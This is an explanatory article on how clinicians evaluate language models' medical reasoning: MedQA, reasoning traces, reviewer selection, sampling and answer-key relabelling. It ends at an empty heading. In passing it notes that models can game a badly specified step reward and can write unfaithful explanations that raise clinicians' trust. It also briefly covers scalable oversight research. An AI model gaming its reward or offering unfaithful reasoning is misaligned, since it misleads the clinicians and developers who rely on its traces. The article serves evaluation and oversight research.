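# How clinicians check the medical reasoning of language models

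## What there is to check in a model's medical answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some reasoning when they answer a medical question. In a clinician review, doctors evaluate a model by reading this reasoning and marking what they find false, missing or unsafe. In a cheaper and far more common method, a computer gives the model a multiple-choice exam and compares its choices with the answer key. This takes seconds and needs no doctor, but it ignores almost everything the model wrote.

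The standard exam of this kind is MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, with questions from real and mock medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. A "MedQA score" nearly always means the score on the English part, which follows the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). That part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set, each with four options and one right answer. The best program tested in the paper got 36.7% of the English test questions right, while guessing would get 25%.

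### Four objects in one question

Vals AI's *MedQA*, a leaderboard page from a company that tests models, includes an example question about a 27-year-old woman with a history of chronic bronchitis and a genetic disease involving a mutation in a chloride transporter. Her brother has similar infections and is infertile. The task is to pick the statement that is most likely true of a vitamin deficiency her illness could cause.

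- A: It may make blood vessels grow into the cornea.
- B: It may cause confusion, paralysed eye muscles and unsteady movement.
- C: Eating a lot of raw eggs may make it worse.
- D: It may show up as a prolonged PT (prothrombin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot).

A reviewer can check four things. The first is the question, which consists of the case and its options. The second is the answer key, the answers that the test set records as correct, which here is D. The third is the trace, or chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before or with its answer. A sound trace could go as follows. The mutation, the bronchitis and the infertile brother point to cystic fibrosis. Thick secretions block the ducts of the pancreas, so too few fat-digesting enzymes reach the gut. The body needs fat to absorb vitamins A, D, E and K, so the patient may run short of them. The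 liver needs vitamin K to make clotting factors, and without enough of it the PT lengthens. Options A, B and C describe shortages of riboflavin, thiamine and biotin, which dissolve in water. The fourth thing to check is the model's final answer, "D".

The question, the answer key, the model's reasoning trace and its final answer can each be flawed. The question may leave out a finding that the doctor needs, or offer two acceptable options. For example, severe lack of vitamin A also damages the cornea, so a careful doctor might hesitate over option A before settling on D. The key may hold the wrong letter. The trace may contain a false step, and the final answer may not follow from the trace. An exam score shows only whether the final answer matches the key, so a mismatch doesn't reveal which of the four is flawed.

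### Right and wrong answers, sound and faulty reasoning

The final answer can be right or wrong and the reasoning sound or flawed, which gives four combinations. The traces in this table are invented for the cystic fibrosis question.

| Final answer | Reasoning | Example | What the accuracy score hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Poor fat absorption, low vitamin K, so D | Whether the model worked D out, recognised it or remembered it |
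| Right | Faulty | "She loses vitamin K in her sweat", so D | A false mechanism that a reader may apply to another patient |
| Wrong | Sound | The sound trace, then "A" by a slip; or "D" against a key that wrongly has A | That the medicine was right |
| Wrong | Faulty | "Chronic infection uses up her thiamine", so B | Which step failed, and how much harm it could do |

Right and wrong answers can each come with or without false logic, and all four combinations occur in practice. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 rationales that GPT-4 wrote for diagnostic questions, and found false logic in 65% of those with wrong answers and 18% of those with right ones. About a third of the wrong answers therefore came with no false logic that the researchers could identify. GPT-4 is several generations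 old, so these rates don't describe current models.

A correct answer to a medical exam question is less informative than it looks, because it earns the same mark however the model reached it. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *From Small to Large* that a model may reason through the case, recognise the answer among the options, or recall the question from its training data, since these exams are widely available online.

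A model can choose the right answer even when a step in its reasoning is wrong. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a MedQA case in which two versions of a small model both chose the correct option, but one version, while weighing another option, confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. Two clinical experts independently flagged the step, yet both versions get the same accuracy score on this question. Right answers with faulty reasoning are also the hardest combination to screen out, because a developer can automatically discard every trace that ends in a wrong answer, but that filter keeps bad traces that end in a right one.

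A model's answer can be marked wrong despite sound reasoning for two reasons. Sometimes the correct diagnosis appears in the model's reasoning trace but not in its final answer. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), which studied 200 traces on rare diagnostic cases, reports this "reasoning-to-output mismatch" at 68.6%. In other cases, the marking or the test item is faulty. *Med-V1* (2026) describes small models that judge whether a medical article supports a claim. Two annotators reviewed 200 of the models' supposed errors and found that in about 70% of them, either the model's answer was acceptable or the claim itself was of poor quality. The sample took equal numbers from each dataset, so this figure is not an estimate for medical tests in general.

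### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

AI developers met the same split in training, and much of the vocabulary of step-by-step review comes from there. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback on its final result only. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two as rewards. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the outcome reward is

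$R_{out}(x, y) = 1$ if a checker accepts $y$, and $0$ otherwise.

The process reward adds up a score for every step,

$R_{proc} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$,

where $r_t$ rates step $t$ in the light of the steps before it. The outcome reward is cheap wherever an automatic checker exists, but it gives no hint of which step caused a failure. The process reward does locate the failure. Someone has to supply all those step scores, though, and a badly specified score invites the model to game it.

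Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared outcome feedback with process feedback on grade-school arithmetic. The two methods produced similar rates of wrong final answers, 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% with process feedback in the simplest setup. They also measured trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contained at least one wrong step. The lowest trace error was 12.4% with reinforcement learning directly on final answers and 3.8% with process-based methods.

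Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) then scaled the idea up to competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled 800,000 individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those labels. This grader rated a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each had only about a 60% chance of being free of error. When it picked the best of many attempts, its choices were right on 78.2% of the test problems, clearly better than those of a grader trained only on final answers. A computer could check the final answers, but people had to label the steps.

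There are also signs in clinical work that a model's answers can improve while its selection of evidence gets worse. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that training a small model on outcomes alone raised its accuracy on a rule-governed clinical classification task from 0.314 to 0.786, but its score for picking out the right evidence fell from 0.353 to 0.184.

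It is less clear whether step-checking carries over from mathematics to medicine, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call this an open question in *FindTheFlaws*. Unlike a line of algebra, a step such as "Start this drug now" may be right in one country or year and wrong in another.

Medical answers are hard to check partly because practice differs from place to place. Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 MedQA questions, most of which an earlier GPT-4 model had gotten wrong. The clinicians had trained mostly in Britain, but the questions are based on American practice. On 97 of the questions, neither clinician gave the answer in the key. The researchers could not tell whether the questions were hard, the key was wrong, or practice differs between the two countries.

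Guidelines also change, so a reasoning step that passes under one edition may fail under the next. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) describes Med-PRM, which checks each step of a trace against clinical guidelines it looks up. This is a sensible way to automate the checking, but its verdicts can only be as current as those guidelines.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, note that decisions about managing a patient often allow more than one defensible plan. *MedUPS* (2026) suggests how this affects scoring. Its questions come from published case reports, and some ask what the doctors should do next. Roughly three quarters of the "failures" on those questions were disagreements about which of several defensible steps came first. That fraction is uncertain because a language model classified the failures and no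 clinician verified the results.

Diagnosis is more clear-cut, but only up to a point. In a study of cognitive diagnosis cited in the distillation audit by Jiang and colleagues, clinicians needed a conference call to settle 298 of 635 cases. Reviewers of medical steps therefore have to state whose practice and which year they judge by, and they need a way to record "acceptable, though I would do otherwise", neither of which is usually necessary in grading mathematics.

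### What a reviewer cannot see in the text

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. The rubric review by Jiang and colleagues takes this definition from the language researchers Jacovi and Goldberg, who treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation can be true without being faithful. Suppose a model had memorised that the answer to the cystic fibrosis question is D, and then wrote the passage about fat and vitamin K to fit that answer. Every sentence of that trace would be true, and a reviewer would be right to pass it, even though the passage played no part in producing the answer.

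By reading a trace, a reviewer can judge whether it is true, complete and safe for someone to read, but not whether it caused the answer. That takes an experiment, such as deleting a step and running the model again. When Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, only about 10% of deletions changed the answer. According to the rubric review, medical teachers' tools for grading a trainee's notes generally assume that the notes are a meaningful account of the trainee's thinking. With a model, that assumption needs to be tested separately.

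Reading traces is still worthwhile because, according to the distillation audit, people use the text whatever its origin. A doctor may rely on it, and a developer may train the next model on it. In either case, a false statement about the kidney can do harm even if the model did not use it to reach its answer. The audit's reviewers therefore judged whether each step was safe to "read, inspect, or reuse" and did not assess the model's inner workings. However, a clean review does not prove that the model thinks like a doctor. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that unfaithful explanations in a clinic are likely to make clinicians trust the system more than they should.

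### Why exam scores no longer settle much

Leading models now score so high on MedQA that the test barely separates them. In April 2026, Vals AI listed thirteen models above 95%, all within 1.3 points of one another, led by OpenAI's o1 at 96.52%. The company has since archived the test as saturated and no longer runs new models on it. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's own runs in September 2026, the best model scored 94.7%, against 87.0% for human experts, and the top four models were statistically tied. Of the 1,273 test questions, 52% were answered correctly by all twelve models in their main comparison, and only 12 questions were missed by every model.

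A model that scores 95% misses about 64 test questions. Some of those have doubtful answer keys, so a lead of half a point may only reflect which model happens to agree with a mistaken key. However, when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed 125 questions across four medical tests because a newer model had judged their keys wrong, outdated or ambiguous, the twelve models stayed in the same order.

A near-perfect score also doesn't mean that a model has mastered medicine. When the same researchers hid the options and asked for a free-text answer, average accuracy on three of the tests, including MedQA, fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The questions themselves probably account for some of that drop. Without its options, the cystic fibrosis question has several good answers (such as night blindness from lack of vitamin A, or soft bones from lack of vitamin D), but a grader whose answer key lists only "prolonged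 PT" would reject them. Nananukul and Kejriwal want future tests to accept more than one defensible answer and to give the reasoning as much weight as the final choice, and both changes would need clinicians.

AI safety researchers also want clinicians' markings for work on scalable oversight, the problem of helping people supervise systems whose work they struggle to verify. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as the search for evaluation methods that keep working after models reach roughly human level. Proposed methods include having one model critique another's answer and having two models debate in front of a human judge. To test such methods, researchers need flawed arguments in which experts have already located the flaw. Otherwise, when a judge rejects a bad argument for a bad reason, researchers could count it as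 a success. Recchia and colleagues built their datasets for this purpose, and medicine is one of the fields they cover.

Medicine suits these experiments because experts can settle what the error was. A common design, called sandwiching, uses a model that outperforms unassisted laypeople but not experts. The best models now outscore the expert baseline on exam questions, so that ordering no longer holds there. But checking a single written step, with time to look things up, is easier than answering the whole exam, and clinicians can still catch a model's errors this way, as the two experts did with the kidney.

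## Choosing reviewers and cases, and deciding what reviewers see

Whether clinicians catch a model's errors depends partly on which reviewers the organiser chooses, which cases they get and what they know about each case. These choices can change a result by more than ten percentage points, though papers tend to describe them in an appendix.

### Who reviews

Some errors are visible only to a specialist. In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) had a model write out the reasoning behind fertility treatment plans. One couple needed genetic testing of their embryos, which requires the laboratory to inject a sperm directly into each egg to keep stray DNA out of the test. Two of the model's three reasoning traces for this couple concluded that ordinary IVF would do, because the man's semen was normal.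 That sounds sensible, and a good general physician might well accept it. The study's two reviewers were reproductive physicians, each with more than ten years' experience.

"Clinician-reviewed" work can involve reviewers with much less experience than that. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project on the safety of medical models, 160 physicians from 14 specialties checked questions and answers, and 47% were in their first or second year of residency. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) used a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers, who averaged three years of experience after qualifying. Junior reviewers are easier to find, and they may do well on exam questions because they studied for exams recently. They are a riskier choice for treatment decisions, where more of the knowledge comes from practice.

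An organiser who is unsure whether to choose junior or senior reviewers can use both. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, a study of models interpreting blood counts, drew two evaluators with five years' experience and two with more than ten at random from the eligible staff of four campuses. A mixed panel lets the organiser check whether seniority changes the scores, and the random draw avoids a panel of volunteers who already have strong opinions about the technology.

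Reviewers should also know how medicine is practised in the country the questions were written for. Recchia and colleagues used a mostly British panel to review American questions. One medical resident, who had passed a British physicians' exam, was the regular reviewer, and nine other doctors took turns as the second. Only one of the nine had passed the American licensing exams. That doctor agreed with the answer key about as often as the better British reviewers did, but on just 35 questions, which is too few to tell us much about whether American training helps. A language barrier can prevent review altogether. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience* left its Chinese questions out of the clinician review because not all of the panel could read them.

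### One reviewer or several

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), 15 psychiatrists scored 120 interview transcripts, with only one psychiatrist scoring each transcript. This covers the most material for a given budget, but nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a bad transcript or a harsh psychiatrist. Balanced allocation keeps harsh reviewers from being concentrated on one side of the comparison, but the individual scores remain ambiguous.

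Statisticians disagree about whether it is worth rating each item more than once. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for the same total number of ratings, rating many documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that a fixed budget can be better spent on fewer items with as many as 100 responses each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reported that more raters are needed when the analysis tracks each rater's habits across items. On a dataset about toxic language, the number needed per item rose from 9 to 20.

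Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so toxicity ratings partly measure how much opinions vary. Whether a claim about vitamin K is true is a matter of fact, although advice such as "start this drug now" leaves more room for opinion. Having 100 physicians read one trace is also impractical. A workable compromise is to assign one reviewer to most traces and at least two, working separately, to a subset large enough to measure agreement. Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *MedCTA* to check a set of medical tasks for AI agents, choosing the shared subset to cover different types of image, body regions and lengths of reasoning. Every item should have two reviewers if other people will treat the labels as the truth.

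### What reviewers may look up

Recchia and colleagues encouraged their clinicians to use any relevant material they could find online, and the clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Open references suit this task because the aim is to check whether a step is true, not to test the doctor's memory. But a reviewer searching for a drug dose could find the exam question and its official answer. To reduce this risk, the researchers dropped questions whose answers appeared on the first page of a Google search.

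It helps to decide in advance which authority reviewers will follow. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes an audit at British Columbia's cancer registry, where experts followed standard national and international guidelines to decide which pathology reports to register. For treatment decisions, the organiser can name a guideline and its edition. Reviewers should note what they looked up so that someone else can check a disputed label. The organiser also needs a rule about reviewers using AI assistants, because the judgement of a reviewer who consults one comes partly from a model.

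### Calibration sessions

Two specialists with the same medical knowledge can still use a scale differently. In a calibration session before the review, they score a few cases and agree on what the scores mean. The two physicians in Liu and colleagues' study first scored ten cases together and discussed any discrepancies, using five-point scales for logic, use of the patient's information and clinical accuracy. Each then scored all 600 traces, three for each of 200 cases, without discussing the ratings.

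Suppose a trace for the cystic fibrosis question contains the step "Cystic fibrosis causes vitamin K deficiency." One reviewer passes it, and the other marks it as an error because the disease raises the risk of deficiency without making it certain. They disagree about how much overstatement to tolerate, and more medical knowledge won't settle that. The session should produce a written rule, with this step as an example, that both of them and any later reviewers can follow.

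Some organisers set a pass mark. In the blood-count study, *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, evaluators repeated a calibration exercise on 20 reports until they reached consensus and a kappa of at least 0.7. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. But 20 items is a weak test. If two reviewers sort 20 items into right and wrong, using each label half the time, they reach 0.7 by agreeing on 17. The margin of error on that kappa is about 0.3 either way, and repeated attempts make it more likely that reviewers pass by luck. Calibration can also spread a mistake. If a persuasive senior physician has a dose wrong, both reviewers may later accept that dose as correct.

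### Random and enriched samples

In a random sample, every case has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample estimates the rate in the whole set. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) used 50 random cases for its clinician ratings, and Liu and colleagues used 200 random fertility cases. But random samples contain few rare cases. Only 22 of the 200 fertility cases involved genetic testing of embryos, and Liu and colleagues caution against reading much into results for so small a group.

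An enriched sample contains extra cases that the organiser expects to go wrong. An extreme example is Adversarial MedQA, the part of the *FindTheFlaws* collection that Recchia and colleagues gave to their mostly British panel. By the answer key, GPT-4 had got 255 of the 319 questions wrong. The researchers chose this 80% failure rate so that the model would do no better than chance on questions with five options. Without seeing the key, both clinicians answered each question and assessed the model's long answer, which generally discussed all five options. When they thought the model was wrong, they explained the flaws in its arguments for its own choice and against the correct one.

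A set like this gives clinicians plenty of flawed reasoning to find and describe, but it can't show how often the model fails, because the researchers chose the share of failures in it.

An enriched sample can still give an overall error rate if the organiser knows how much it favours each group. Suppose a judge model (a language model that grades another model's work) flags 20% of all steps as suspect. Clinicians review 100 flagged steps and find 70 errors, then review 100 unflagged steps and find 10. The raw error rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Weighting each group by its real share gives

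$0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.22$,

so the estimate for the whole set is 22%. The distillation audit by Jiang and colleagues used this kind of weighting. Their two experts each labelled 450 steps, 150 from each of three models, spread evenly over five kinds of reasoning step, and the researchers then weighted the results back to the full set.

Weighting cannot make up for cases that had no chance of selection. Jiang and colleagues left out steps that their judge model had labelled uncertain, so the experts' rates don't cover those steps. Gondara and colleagues sampled only reports that older software had flagged as tumours for the registry, so their audit could not find tumours the software had missed. Cases can also drop out after selection. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context*, the panel completed 89 of the 100 sampled tasks. If reviewers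 tend to skip hard tasks, the completed ones will make the model look better than it is.

### How many traces to review

For a random sample, the number of steps depends on the expected error rate $p$ and the acceptable margin of error $d$. With 95% confidence,

$n = \dfrac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$.

An organiser who expects errors in 20% of steps and wants an estimate within 5 percentage points needs about 246 steps ($3.84 \times 0.16 / 0.0025$).

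That formula assumes that the steps are independent, and steps from the same trace usually aren't. A model that misreads a blood test early on may repeat the mistake three times. The intra-trace correlation, $\rho$, expresses how alike the steps of a trace are. It is 0 if one wrong step says nothing about the others, and 1 if the steps of a trace are always all right or all wrong. With $m$ steps per trace, the organiser multiplies the sample by the design effect,

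$1 + (m - 1)\rho$.

The trained model in the distillation audit averaged 7 steps per trace. With 7 steps and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 6 \times 0.2 = 2.2$. The review then needs about 541 steps, which means 78 traces. The correlation is a guess until a pilot has measured it, and it matters a good deal:

| Intra-trace correlation | Design effect | Steps needed | Traces of 7 steps |
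|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 246 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 394 | 57 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 541 | 78 |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 836 | 120 |

Comparing two models takes more traces. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 30%, with the same correlation, the organiser needs about 92 traces from each model. Rare dangerous errors are even harder to detect. If reviewers read 78 traces and find none, up to about 4% of the model's traces could still contain one. The organiser therefore has good reason to add an enriched sample and report it separately.

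Tighter margins get expensive quickly. Gondara and colleagues ran their audit as an equivalence trial, a design that aims to show that two methods differ by less than a set margin. Their formula was

$N = 2\left(\dfrac{z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}}{\delta}\right)^2 p(1-p)$,

where $\delta$ is the margin, $p$ is the experts' expected accuracy and the two $z$ values set the risks of a false pass and a false alarm. With a margin of 2 points, an accuracy of 98% and both $z$ values at 1.96, they needed 1,506 reports. Sorting a report into one of two classes is quick work. Few organisers could afford as many full traces.

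### What to hide from reviewers

A reviewer who knows which model wrote a trace may rate a famous model more generously. Liu and colleagues therefore hid model names and prompting methods from the physicians. They also gave each physician the cases in a different random order. *From Answers to Arguments* also hid the scores an automatic grader had given the same traces.

Reviewers may recognize a model by its style even when its name is removed. In the audit by Jiang and colleagues, the original model often wrote numbered lists while the trained one wrote smoother prose, and a reviewer could soon learn to tell them apart. The psychiatric study, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, stripped formatting marks from its transcripts and never gave one psychiatrist both halves of a matched pair. It could not hide conversation length, so it tested whether length was associated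 with the ratings. The blood-count study deleted one model's visible reasoning because the other two models had shown none. That works for grading answers, but not for reviewing the reasoning traces themselves.

Reviewers should also work without seeing each other's labels. Ashraf and colleagues calculated agreement before letting their clinicians settle disagreements. If the discussion comes first, the agreement figure is a poor guide to what each clinician would have decided alone. Recchia and colleagues report a small lapse in another part of their collection, where the main reviewer of surgical arguments could see the second reviewer's conclusions on five questions.

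Whether to show reviewers the answer key is a harder choice. A reviewer who knows the answer can interpret an isolated step more easily, but may also read it with hindsight and mark down a step that reasonably considers another diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues saw signs of this in their judge model. With the key, the judge found errors in 61.8% of the steps in which the trained model raised or weighed a diagnosis, compared with 43.3% in a run without it. The second run also covered fewer questions, and the judge was told not to penalise a step merely for considering an alternative, so the key may not explain the whole drop. The key may also influence clinicians more or less than it did this judge.

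One solution is to reveal the answer key halfway through grading. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, a study of whether watermarks (hidden statistical signals that identify machine-written text) damage medical reasoning. When comparing reasoning traces, the grader first scores them without knowing the correct answer, judging how efficient and coherent the reasoning is, whether it supports the final answer and how well it deals with the wrong options. The grader then sees the key and scores the use of medical terms and the accuracy of the diagnosis. They designed this procedure for a judge model, but it should suit people too, as long as the software locks the first scores before it shows the key. A clinician who has also recorded their own answer by then is well placed to challenge the key.

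### Telling reviewers how often the model fails

Recchia and colleagues changed their instructions partway through Adversarial MedQA, which created a small natural experiment. For the first 149 questions, the clinicians did not know that the set was weighted towards questions the model got wrong. For the remaining 170, they knew that the model did "rather poorly" on such questions and got only 20% right according to the answer key. Clinician 1, the regular reviewer, agreed with the model on 69.1% of the early questions and 57.6% of the later ones. The rate of agreement with the model hardly changed for the pool of second reviewers, from 53.7% to 54.1%.

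The warning probably made Clinician 1 more sceptical. If the later questions had just made the model's mistakes easier to spot, the second group should have changed as well. But the warning was not assigned at random, and the drop is only modestly significant (p = 0.037). Clinician 1 also trusted the model far more than the others did at the start, and so had more room to change.

Radiologists' expectations similarly affect how long they study an image. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalysed two experiments in which 22 experienced readers examined 30 chest X-rays, half of them normal. The readers spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected 9 abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22.

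The true error rate also affects how well reviewers detect errors, even if nobody tells them what it is. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in ordinary breast screening, where about 1% of cases had cancer, than in a test set where cancer was common. Clinicians reviewing a set of traces selected to include more errors may therefore catch errors that they would miss when reviewing traces from a model that is usually right.

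Reviewers may not correct a false expectation on their own. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found that both experts and novices adjusted their threshold to the real frequency of abnormal cells only when they got feedback. Trace reviewers rarely get feedback, so what they hear at the start could affect the whole review. The organiser should give everyone the same statement before the first case, keep it unchanged throughout the review and publish its wording with the results.

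## Checking whether the answer key is right

Clinicians who review a model's reasoning often start with the answers marked wrong and look for the step that failed. But if the answer key is wrong, a reviewer may search sound reasoning for a mistake that isn't there, or mark a true step as an error because it leads away from the recorded answer. Reviewers therefore need to check the key before they label any steps.

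### Five faults

A question may have lost a figure or a test result that a doctor needs to answer it. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, traced MedQA questions to their original question banks. One question concerns a 72-year-old woman in intensive care with breathlessness and palpitations. The text refers to a graph of the pressure and volume in her left ventricle over one heartbeat, shown next to a normal one, but MedQA doesn't include the graph. The answer options include a leaking valve and a stiff heart wall, which change the graph in different ways.

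Some missing images are harder to spot because the question doesn't mention them. Another question describes a 43-year-old woman with burning behind the breastbone, a chronic cough and hand pain in winter. The original included a chest scan showing scarred lungs, which changes the likely diagnosis from ordinary heartburn to systemic sclerosis, a disease that stiffens the skin and internal organs. Searching the test for phrases like "is shown" would find the question about the graph but miss this one.

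A key error is a recorded answer that competent clinicians reject after seeing it. A suspected case comes from PubMedQA, a test made up of yes, no or maybe questions about the findings of published studies. The question is whether the Barthel index, a score of how well people manage daily activities, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The key's answer is yes, but all twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison answered no. No clinician has settled the matter, so the two researchers list the question for review rather than calling the key wrong.

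A question is ambiguous if more than one of the offered answers is reasonable. In a MedQA question that Liu, Liu and Wright found, a three-month-old girl coughs and struggles to breathe while feeding, and has a murmur that suggests a hole between the lower chambers of the heart. The options include a missing piece of chromosome 22 (a 22q11 deletion) and the mother's drinking during pregnancy, either of which can cause such a hole. MedQA still has this version, but the question's source later added a sentence in which the doctor notices tetany, an involuntary muscle spasm, while taking the girl's blood pressure. Tetany is a sign of low calcium. Children with a 22q11 deletion often have low calcium because the glands that regulate it have not developed properly, so the added sentence makes the deletion the best answer.

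Guidelines can also change after an answer key is written. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the recommended age for most adults to start colorectal cancer screening from 50 to 45. MedQA dates from 2020, so a model that gives the current advice would lose credit on any question whose key follows the older advice.

Finally, the text of a question may be corrupt. MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, includes one about a child's molar. One of its options begins "All buccal cusp are fo same size>" and runs straight into a claim about the cusps on the tongue side. A reader cannot tell whether the ">" is a mistyped full stop or means "greater than". Ten of the twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested chose the same answer, which differed from the one in the key.

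These faults can look alike, since each may show up as a model disagreeing with the key. They also overlap, as the questions about the infant and the graph both lack information. But the graph was in the source and got lost in copying, while the source itself originally left out the infant's tetany. Comparing MedQA with the source as it stood in 2020 would have revealed the missing graph but no fault in the question about the infant.

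### Relabelling MedQA with 18 physicians

The two-step check of a medical answer key comes from a Google project on Med-Gemini, a family of medical models. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) had 18 primary care physicians in the United States review all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set. They chose US physicians because the questions follow the American licensing exam, and they collected at least three independent ratings for each question.

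1. The physician saw the question and its four options without the key, said whether any option was appropriate, and selected one or more.
2. The physician said whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or a lab result, and whether having it would change the answer.
3. The physician then saw the key and said whether the answer had changed. If it had, the physician selected again.

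Revealing the answer key late guards against hindsight, since a doctor who already knows the answer may feel that nothing was missing from the question. But a doctor who never sees the key can't reject it, and may have picked another option by mistake or because of a gap in knowledge.

The researchers flagged a rating as a label error if the physician's final selection left out the recorded answer, and as ambiguous if it included more than one option. They had no separate flag for outdated guidelines, so a physician who rejected an old recommendation would have triggered the label error flag.

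Three physicians will often disagree about whether a question is faulty, and the result depends on how the organiser combines their votes. Saab and colleagues used bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from the ratings they had. For each question they drew a committee of three ratings at random, putting each rating back before the next draw, so the same physician could fill two or even three seats. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the results. If a share $p$ of a question's physicians raise a flag, a committee raises it unanimously with probability $p^3$ and by majority with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. For a question with three physicians, this gives:

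| Physicians who flag the question | Unanimous committee | Majority of the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 4% | 26% |
| 2 of 3 | 30% | 74% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |

A disputed question therefore counts as partly faulty, and the variation between committees shows how much the total depends on who reviewed which questions.

Under the unanimous rule, 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% had a label error and 0.7% were ambiguous, so 7.4%, or about 94 questions, were unfit for use. The majority rule excluded up to 20.9%, or about 266 questions. People who quote the 7.4% should add that it comes from the unanimous rule.

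Individual physicians objected to the key much more often than committees did. Their ratings for label errors matched the unanimous verdict 87.6% of the time. Members of a unanimous committee all agree, so nearly all of the remaining 12.4% must be objections that the rest of the committee did not share. Adding the 2.9% that committees upheld suggests that a single physician rejected the key on roughly 15% of the questions. Anyone who hires one doctor to check a key should expect many objections, most of which a second and third doctor would not support.

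Med-Gemini's accuracy rose only modestly when the researchers removed questions with missing information or label errors, from 91.1% to 91.8% under the unanimous rule and to 92.9% under the majority rule. Removing questions with label errors had the largest effect. Removing questions with missing information made no significant difference, which suggests that the model often reached the recorded answer without the missing figure.

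### Whether the reveal corrected the physicians or swayed them

The answers of any two physicians overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the answer key, and by about 75% afterwards. The overlap rose because many physicians changed their answers to be closer to the key. There are two explanations for these changes.

The doctors may have recognised a better answer. They worked in primary care but were answering questions from many specialties, spent an average of just over four minutes on each, and had not been told to look anything up. A doctor who has half forgotten a rare metabolic disease can easily choose the wrong option and then see at once why the recorded one is right. If so, seeing the recorded answer corrected careless or ill-informed choices, and the later ratings are the better ones.

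The doctors may also have deferred to the key's authority, which psychologists would call anchoring. An examining board backs the official answer, and accepting it takes less effort than arguing. If doctors defer like this, they will agree with the key more often even where it is wrong, so the increase would not be evidence that the key is medically correct.

The data offer some evidence for correction rather than blind deference. On questions where Med-Gemini agreed with the key, the overlap between physicians rose from 51.2% to 77.9%, closing 55% of the gap to full agreement. On questions where Med-Gemini disagreed with the key, the overlap rose from 36.4% to 54.8%, closing only 29% of the gap. If the physicians had deferred blindly, these shares should have been similar. They resisted the key more often when a capable model also disagreed with it, so they were probably judging the recorded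 answer on its merits at least some of the time.

But some physicians also seem to have compromised, keeping their own answer and adding the official one after it was revealed. Among questions that had passed the filters for missing information and label errors, physicians selected an average of 1.065 options before the reveal and 1.119 after it. Those who added the official answer may have judged both acceptable, or they may have been politely avoiding a dispute, and the two look the same in the data.

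Deference matters more under a strict voting rule. If each physician independently gives in to a wrong key 30% of the time, all three will hold out against only 34% of the wrong keys ($0.7^3$). The 2.9% estimate for label errors is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Using the disagreement from before the key was revealed would greatly overstate the number of wrong keys.

An organiser can measure deference directly by showing physicians a deliberately false key on a small share of the questions and counting how often they accept it. Saab and colleagues did not do this. An easier precaution is to require a written reason, with a reference, from anyone who changes their answer after seeing the key. The organiser should also keep each physician's answers from before and after seeing the key, because the first answer cannot be recovered later.

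### Tracing questions back to their source

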